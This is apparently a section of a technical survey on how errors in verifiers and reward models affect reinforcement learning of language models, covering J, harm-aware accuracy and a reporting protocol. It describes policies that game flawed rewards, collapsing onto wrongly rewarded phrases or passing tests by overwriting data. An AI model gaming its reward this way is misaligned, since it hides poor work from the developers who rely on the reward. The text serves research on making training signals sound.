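Shang and colleagues use this analysis to sort errors in the reward by their effect:

| Effect | Error in the reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one |
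| Harmful | A bad output that is likelier than the best one gets an above-average reward |
| Benign | An output gets a wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average, unless it is the best output |
| Benign | A very improbable output gets any wrong reward |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward |

Rewarding a wrong output can be benign if the reward is still below average. This can never happen with a pass/fail signal, because a wrong output that passes gets the highest possible reward. With such a signal, the beneficial errors are rejections of partly correct work.

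Shang and colleagues tested whether rejecting partly correct outputs helps by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting a response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and another gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at first, the half points could lead it to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs, the model learned both instructions from half points but failed to do so from the all-or-nothing reward, so rejecting partly correct outputs can help or hurt.

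The categories can also switch when outputs share features. If the mediocre output is very similar to the best one, rewarding it also makes the best one more likely, and rejecting it can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. Likewise, moderately rewarding a bad output can help if it closely resembles the best one. A detection rate would count that reward as a missed error, although catching it would make training worse.

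### When rarity protects a policy

The claim that errors in improbable outputs are benign has a precise condition:

$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Z is the set of outputs with wrong rewards, and π₀(Z) is their total probability before training. Δ is the largest error in these rewards, B is the length of the longest feature vector, and T is the training time. If the condition holds, the wrong rewards change the probability of any set of outputs by at most ε up to time T.

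With B, T and Δ all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, the wrongly rewarded outputs must have a total probability below 0.02/e¹⁰, or about 9 in 10 million. Doubling the training time lowers this limit to about 4 in 100 billion. These figures only illustrate how the bound behaves, because T is not a number of steps and B has no obvious value for a real language model.

The proof also allows the total probability of the wrongly rewarded outputs to grow by a factor of up to e^(4B²T). When B is 1, this factor is about 55 for T = 1 and nearly 3,000 for T = 2. These outputs make little difference by time T only because their total probability was so small at the start.

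An error above the limit isn't necessarily harmful, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The limit is also too strict to be much use to an evaluator. By the rule of three, showing that an error's probability is below 9 in 10 million would take more than three million outputs without the error. A full training run in the arithmetic experiment produced only 128,000 outputs, so an error at the limit would probably never have appeared.

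In the arithmetic experiment, the least frequent sequences appeared in about 5% of answers, more than 50,000 times the limit. Their lower frequency protected the policy from "let me verify" but not from "add the first", although the two were about equally common. The logit equation plausibly explains this difference. An answer containing "let me verify" always earns the full reward, but its probability rises slowly because it starts low, while more common correct answers with the same reward gain probability faster. "Add the first" tends to appear in correct answers, which probably share many features, so rewarding other correct answers helps to make it more likely too.

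An error cannot harm a policy's training if the policy never makes it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the signal that ruined the other two models did not harm it. Neither study covers an error that appears once in a thousand outputs, which is too common for the illustrative limit and too rare for the experiment with sequences.

### Wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes

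Errors that a policy already makes frequently should have the opposite effect, because training will reward them from the first step. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against answer keys made from its own wrong answers. They removed the mislabelled correct answers mentioned earlier, which left 12,769 problems. They did this because earlier research, which reported that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones, had included such answers among its wrong keys.

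The model trained with wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two groups of competition problems. Yet its average reward during training was 149% higher, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have preferred the wrong keys. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the policy earns easy rewards for its existing mistakes and stops exploring alternatives. The loss in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

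Frequency doesn't fully explain an error's effect on training. Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys. The model would rarely match these, so few wrong answers can have earned a reward, but it still finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained version.

A random key also makes the signal reject nearly every correct answer, which may be why the result was so bad. In a group of 16 answers, a single accidental match gets an advantage of about +3.9, with no correct answers rewarded alongside it. A few such matches could then have determined what the policy learned. If so, the weight of a rare false acceptance depends on whether the signal also rewards correct answers.

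With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried the correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false rejection rate. Even when given the true rates, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO, and it left the policy at least 3.1 points behind one trained with correct keys. The correction assumes that errors are random, but these errors depended on the question.

Human mistakes were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

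Random reversals of the signal's verdicts can do far less damage. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the signal reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. They argue that this doesn't contradict Zhu and Kang's results, because random reversals and a model's own mistakes are different kinds of error. That seems right, but other models may not tolerate random reversals as well. In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed, and 44 of the survey's 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

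### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues also tried to turn their categories into a better way of choosing reward models. Evaluators usually test a reward model on sets of outputs for the same prompt, each containing one output that is better than the others. Ranking accuracy is the share of sets in which the better output gets the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy is more lenient:

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\}\right]$$

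Here r is the reward model's score, y⁺ is the better output for prompt x, and the y_k⁻ are the worse ones. V̄(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt, estimated from ten sampled outputs. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the better output scores 0.2 and the only other output scores 0.3. Ranking accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as a mistake if the policy's average score is 0.1, but counts it as a success if the average is 0.5, because then neither output should gain probability. Mistakes counted as successes stay in the denominator instead of getting a weight of zero, so harm-aware accuracy can never be lower than ranking accuracy.

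Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used a separate reward model as the reference judgement, then compared each accuracy score with the improvement from training. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, the 95% confidence interval for even a correlation of 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8.

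They also weighted each set by the policy's probability of producing its outputs, adjusted for length, and found no consistent benefit. This is evidence against one way of weighting errors by frequency, but it doesn't show whether on-policy samples are useful, because reweighting an existing dataset cannot add errors it lacks.

One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, shows how little either score can reveal:

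| | Training Llama-3.2-1B | Training OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Change in reference reward | −1.945 | +0.281 |

One reward model produced the largest gain of all 13 on OLMo but did severe damage on Llama, where the other 12 all produced gains. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but this reward model's score differed by only 0.4 points between the two policies.

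### Recomputing the weights

A weight based on an error's effect on training is specific to one policy and training method. In the arithmetic experiment, accepting approximate answers made the two base models stop improving, but it made Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapse at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%. The researchers think Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed because it could already get close to the right answer, so greater accuracy would not have raised its reward.

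An error's effect also depends on how often training uses the exact signal and on what other errors the signal contains. Using the exact signal on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every other step. When the researchers combined the rule that accepted "Certainly" with the one that rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

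Recomputing the weights can take a lot of work. Estimating the conditional advantages required correct verdicts on 10,240 answers. A program can provide these instantly for arithmetic, but an expert who needed five minutes per answer would take about 850 hours. The evaluator must also know which patterns the signal wrongly rewards before measuring their conditional advantage, and finding those patterns is often the hardest part when the signal comes from a real judge.

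These weights can also be close to zero for severe errors that training would not make more common. In the earlier example, a coding model deletes a customer's database once in a million uses. If deletions are just as rare in training, the policy will hardly ever produce one there, so rewarding them would not make them noticeably more common and their weight would be close to zero. Penalising them would not make them noticeably rarer either, so customers would keep losing data at the same rate. To change that rate through training, the developer would need to add prompts on which the policy deletes databases more often. Whether the signal rewarded or penalised deletions would then affect how common they became, so they would get a larger weight.

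## From a detection rate to a decision to train

No detection rate is high enough by itself to justify training on a signal, because a signal that catches every error might also reject every correct output. The best-known threshold is a Youden's J of zero, where J is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. In a simple model of training, a policy improves if J is above zero and gets worse if J is below zero. This threshold is valid only if the error rates are measured on the policy's own outputs and the signal's mistakes depend only on whether an output is correct.

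### Where the J rule comes from

Suppose a signal gives a reward of 1 to every output it accepts and 0 to every output it rejects. With a false rejection rate of 10%, a correct output earns 0.9 on average. With a false acceptance rate of 30%, a wrong output earns 0.3. Writing a for the false acceptance rate and b for the false rejection rate, the gap between the two averages is

$$E[r \mid \text{correct}] - E[r \mid \text{wrong}] = (1-b) - a = J$$

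This assumes that the signal treats all correct outputs alike and all wrong outputs alike. Cai and colleagues, who correct for false rejections, also model a checker as a noisy channel with two fixed error rates.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which leaves the gap unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ. In large groups, the average advantage of a correct output is therefore J/σ higher than that of a wrong one. Let p be the share of the outputs for a prompt that are wrong, and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, Rad and colleagues show that p changes at the rate

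$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive as long as the policy produces both correct and wrong outputs, so the sign of J determines whether errors become rarer or more common. Change is slow when p is close to 0 or 1. If the policy never produces a correct output, p stays at 1 however good the signal is.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps. They treated a test suite's verdicts as exact, randomly reversed some of them, and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems.

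| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved at every positive J, barely changed at zero, and lost nearly all its ability at −0.1. Rad and colleagues suspect that programs exceeding the length limit contributed to the collapse. These programs automatically scored zero, which may have pushed the real J below −0.1.

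### Which mistake costs more

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, the model did better when all the mistakes were false rejections. Rad and colleagues cite their formula for the end of training as support, but that formula implies that wrong outputs eventually disappear faster when there are no false rejections.

The division by σ is a better explanation. Suppose that 12.8% of the outputs are correct on every prompt. If the signal rejects 70% of the correct outputs and accepts no wrong ones, only 3.8% of all outputs earn a reward, and a rare reward produces a large advantage. In groups of eight, the advantage of a correct output is then on average about 0.75 higher than that of a wrong one. If the signal instead accepts 70% of the wrong outputs and rejects no correct ones, 74% of all outputs earn a reward and the difference is about 0.60.

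For a policy that is right 87.2% of the time, these two figures would swap. At equal J, false acceptances may therefore do more harm than false rejections only while the policy gets most answers wrong. Rad and colleagues tested only one model, which never solved more than about a fifth of the problems, so their experiment can't show whether this is true.

### Whether more training makes up for errors

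The equation also implies that any positive J eventually leads to the same result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the steps required. Their runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would have caught up.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) found that the gap persisted in two small Qwen2.5 models trained on school mathematics, even with far more computation. The extra computation went into sampling more outputs per prompt, though, rather than training for longer.

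Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from the original model. With this penalty, the equation no longer predicts the same final result for every positive J. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more wrong outputs at that point. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training in which random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. A positive J is therefore a minimum requirement and does not guarantee that training will recover the performance lost to errors.

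### How many wrong verdicts training can tolerate

Some researchers have looked for a tolerable error rate by reversing more and more verdicts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In their main experiment, each time the model attempted a problem, they chose at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of programs it wrote.

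Gupta and Joshi report that, in this work, reversing up to 15% of groups kept the best score within two points of the score with exact tests. The revised paper, which has more runs, reports an average loss of less than one point up to 20%, about two points at 30%, and substantially more at 40% and above. These averages are uncertain. With only 90 validation problems, the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues state that their results do not establish an accuracy threshold.

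Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild kind of error. In the example at the start, three sorting programs passed with an advantage of +1.29 each and five failed with −0.77. Reversing all eight scores only flips the signs, to −1.29 and +0.77. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, and J is also 0.6.

Reversing a single program's score changes the whole group's advantages in a less orderly way. Qwen's best score was 0.900 with exact tests. It was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues reversed all the scores in 10% of groups, 0.864 when they reversed 10% of program scores independently, and 0.854 when they reversed 10% of individual test results. J was 0.8 in all three reversal cases, so it doesn't fully determine the outcome even for random errors, although two of these scores come from only two runs each.

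In the experiment mentioned in the last section, from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the verdict on every answer to a chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, J is 0.2 on average, but it is −1 on the reversed questions and 1 on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B still came within four points of its score when trained without errors, presumably because what it learned from the other 60% carried over. With half the questions reversed, J is zero, and the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4.

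A policy can also appear to learn when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The benchmark may have been in the model's earlier training data, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Other explanations involve the training algorithm and the model's behavior before this training, and researchers still disagree about them. A gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a signal works.

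None of these random reversals gave the policy a trick to learn, but the signal that accepted any arithmetic answer containing "reason step by" gave it one, and the policy collapsed. Yet when training began, only 12.8% of answers contained the phrase and about 80% of all answers were wrong, so the false acceptance rate was at most 16%. With no false rejections, J was at least 0.84.

### The sorting tests pass

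Consider the sorting tests from the first section again, and suppose that they also reject 10% of the policy's correct programs. They caught 48.6% of the policy's own wrong programs, so

$$J = 0.486 - 0.10 = 0.386$$

This is well above zero. With 100 independent wrong programs and 100 correct ones, the 95% interval for J would be about 0.27 to 0.50. But the average hides large differences between kinds of error.

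| Kind of error | Share of the policy's wrong programs | Average reward | Average reward of correct code minus this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 10% | 0 | +0.9 |
| Wrong order | 30% | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Dropped duplicates | 58% | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Overwritten data | 2% | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| **All** | **100%** | **0.514** | **+0.386** |

A program that overwrites the caller's list earns more on average than a correct one. A tight memory limit could have this effect, because a correct program has to copy the list and one that overwrites it does not. (If the false rejections came from something that affected both equally, such as random time-outs, the gap would be zero.)

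Overwriting may not take over even if the gap is negative. Suppose half of the policy's programs are correct, so that 1% overwrite the list. If we use the logit equation from the last section without shared features and treat each kind of program as a single output, the logit for correct code at first rises about 33 times as fast as the logit for overwriting. The main danger is that the tests do nothing to discourage overwriting. On a prompt where every wrong program overwrites the list, J would be −0.1, and the equation predicts that overwriting would spread.

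J can also fall during training, even if the tests stay the same. The tests strongly discourage crashes and wrong order, so these errors should disappear first. If only the other two kinds remained, in the same proportions, the detection rate would be 19.3% and J would be 0.093. If dropped duplicates then disappeared too, J would be −0.1.

### Why other detection rates don't fit the rule

The other three detection rates for the same tests would give values of 0.825 for mutants, 0.425 with equal weight per kind of error, and 0.212 with costs included. All three happen to be positive, but the rule depends on the average reward of a wrong output drawn from the policy, which none of these rates measures.

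Suppose a different policy overwrites the list in 95% of its wrong programs and drops duplicates in the other 5%. The tests catch only 1% of its errors, so J is −0.09 and training should make the policy worse. The figure from the mutants would still be 0.825, because the mutants don't depend on the policy.

Weighting by severity can cause the opposite mistake. If the severity of overwriting in the original example were 1,000 instead of 100, the weighted detection rate would fall to 8.3%. Subtracting the false rejection rate would give −0.017, from which a developer could wrongly conclude that training would make the policy worse. Severity doesn't affect the update, because an overwriting program earns a reward of 1 whether the data it destroys is worth $100 or $1 million. A developer who wants severity to affect training has to build it into the reward.

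Even a rate measured on the right policy's outputs can mislead when it pools prompts, because GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt. Zhang places the leaky test suites well inside the region where J is positive, which fits the finding that false acceptances did not spread. But the real bugs that the suites rewarded were concentrated in certain tasks, so Zhang concludes that averages are too coarse for checking rewards.

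Plain accuracy is also a poor substitute for J. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. Applying these limits elsewhere would be a mistake. If 90% of a policy's outputs are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of them at random has an accuracy of 82% but a J of zero.

### Fixed error sets and reward models

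Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, before the policy has produced any outputs. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such a score predicts results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. In most domains, each prompt has one acceptable output and three unacceptable ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the acceptable one highest. The outputs come from 20 language models and some human writers, and the set of errors is fixed.

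The overall score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, so the 160 prompts about following precise instructions count as much as the 495 about staying on topic. In the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with an average of 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5. In mathematics, Gemini scores 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6, so someone training a policy for mathematics might reasonably prefer Gemini despite its lower average.

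Malik and colleagues found that the overall score correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N outputs and the reward model picks one. The score was a weaker guide to performance in reinforcement learning with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy were built from different families of base model, so picking the reward model with the highest score was not enough.

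This difference makes sense. In best-of-N selection, as in the benchmark, the reward model compares a few outputs and the policy stays the same. In reinforcement learning, each choice changes the policy and therefore the outputs the reward model judges next.

### Which outputs to use, and how far apart to score them

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks in the right order. They argue that this share can be misleading unless the prompts come from the training set and the outputs from the current policy, because the reward model scores only those outputs during training. The argument for on-policy samples is the same.

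Even accuracy on the right outputs is not enough, because it ignores the size of the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues measure these with the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

Here y and y′ are two independent outputs from the policy π for the prompt x. The variance is low if the reward model gives similar scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write.

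Suppose a policy is equally likely to write a poor, a fair or a good output. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which is the right order, but the variance of the scores is only 0.00007. Another scores them 0.3, 0 and 1. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, by ranking the poor output above the fair one, but its scores have a variance of 0.18, and it scores the good output far above the other two.

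Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The limit is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward's variance, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the limit ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a simplified policy arbitrarily more slowly than a much less accurate one can. In their experiments, a reward model sometimes trained a policy better than the reference reward did, because the model's scores were further apart.

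The proofs cover training on the raw scores. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, which would remove much of the difference in the three-output example. Razin and colleagues report, however, that the practical lessons also hold for GRPO.

Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. The difference can be as large as in the last section, where the same reward model helped OLMo and damaged Llama, although low variance may not have been the cause there.

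### J or precision

Gupta and Joshi list an unresolved disagreement about what to maximise. Some of the advice they cite prioritises precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Rad and colleagues recommend estimating J early and training only if it is positive, but they also warn that false acceptances are especially dangerous.

The two measures can favour different signals. Suppose that 12.8% of a policy's outputs are correct, as they were for Rad's untrained model.

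| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 70% | 10% |
| J | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Precision | 100% | 57% |
| Average advantage of correct outputs over wrong ones, groups of eight | 0.75 | 1.68 |

Signal A rewards no wrong outputs, whereas 43% of the outputs that signal B rewards are wrong. However, B favours correct outputs more than twice as strongly as A does. If B's errors are random, B is the better choice. But if the wrong outputs it accepts all share a property that the policy can learn to produce, they could become more common during training, and A would be safer. The choice therefore depends on what kind of wrong outputs B accepts, and neither J nor precision measures that.

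Precision also depends on how often the policy is right, as in the comparison of contest test suites. If the policy were right 80% of the time, B's precision would be 97% with the same two error rates.

The experimental case for precision has weakened. Plesner and colleagues trained policies with two language models as judges. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. That difference may not explain the result because, as they point out, each judge was scoring a different policy, and a policy that gets worse lowers its judge's precision by itself.

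They also varied the two error rates separately, but the experiment's design could not show which kind of error was more harmful. One random draw decided whether to reject all the correct outputs in a group, and another decided whether to accept all the wrong ones. If only one of these happened, every output got the same score and the policy learned nothing from that group. Swapping the two error rates therefore made no difference, apart from the effect of penalties for bad formatting. The revised paper makes no general recommendation to put precision first.

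Low precision matters less if a signal's verdicts count only as evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker with a precision of 25% to 39%. It improved training when its verdicts adjusted the weights in a vote among the policy's answers, but made training worse when it was used to discard answers.

### Matching the denominator to the decision

| Decision | Errors in the denominator | How to count them |
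|---|---|---|
| Compare two signals for training | The same wrong outputs for both, sampled from the policy and labelled without relying on either signal | By frequency, alongside both false rejection rates |
| Find gaps in a signal | Mutants, planted bugs, generated cases and listed types | Each pattern of failure once |
| Start a run | The untrained policy's wrong outputs on the training prompts | By frequency, with J for each prompt or group of prompts and the gap for each common kind of error |
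| Continue a run | New wrong outputs from the current policy, and the earlier sets | By frequency, with the number of rewarded errors |
| Guard against rare harm | Collected or planted examples of each severe error | Each class separately, with a minimum detection rate |

Finding gaps does not require a representative sample, so it can begin before there is a policy to sample. Ray recommends testing checkers on deliberately faulty outputs before paying for a training run. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to test them without a human judge. The evaluator rewrites a correct answer without changing its meaning, so any rejection is a mistake. To find false acceptances, the evaluator changes the meaning and sees whether the checker still accepts the answer. Repairs can then focus on the areas with the most errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of the work on leaky suites,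 repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false acceptances.

Starting a run takes more labelling, because J has to be positive on individual prompts, not just on average. An early audit like Zhang's can show which prompts need closer checking. The developer should also check whether the accepted errors share a feature, such as a phrase or an empty answer.

### What to report

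Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies of imperfect signals. Researchers would measure both error rates, or J with its margin of error, on outputs sampled from the policy itself at the start and end of training. They would test false acceptances and false rejections separately and state whether the errors are random or systematic. If a language model is the judge, they would try to fool it. They would also report the rate of invalid responses, discussed earlier.

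The report should identify the signal's exact version and settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewritten answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* notes that benchmark results almost never include this information.

For the training run, the protocol recommends reporting a trusted reward alongside the training reward, the final score as well as the best one, and results from several random seeds, broken down by problem and category. It also recommends testing more than one family of models and comparing the signal with random rewards. Comparing with random rewards would reveal gains that need no useful signal, like Qwen2.5-Math-7B's.

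The protocol doesn't require reporting everything that affects a detection rate. Anyone reporting a rate should also state where the wrong outputs came from, at what temperature the policy produced them, who or what judged them, and whether the rate counts outputs, distinct failures or tasks. They should include the weights and the raw counts so that readers can recalculate the rate with different weights.

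The main entry for the sorting tests could read: "The tests had J = 0.39 on the untrained policy's own programs, counting each program once. They rejected 10% of correct programs and detected neither of the two programs that overwrote the caller's list."
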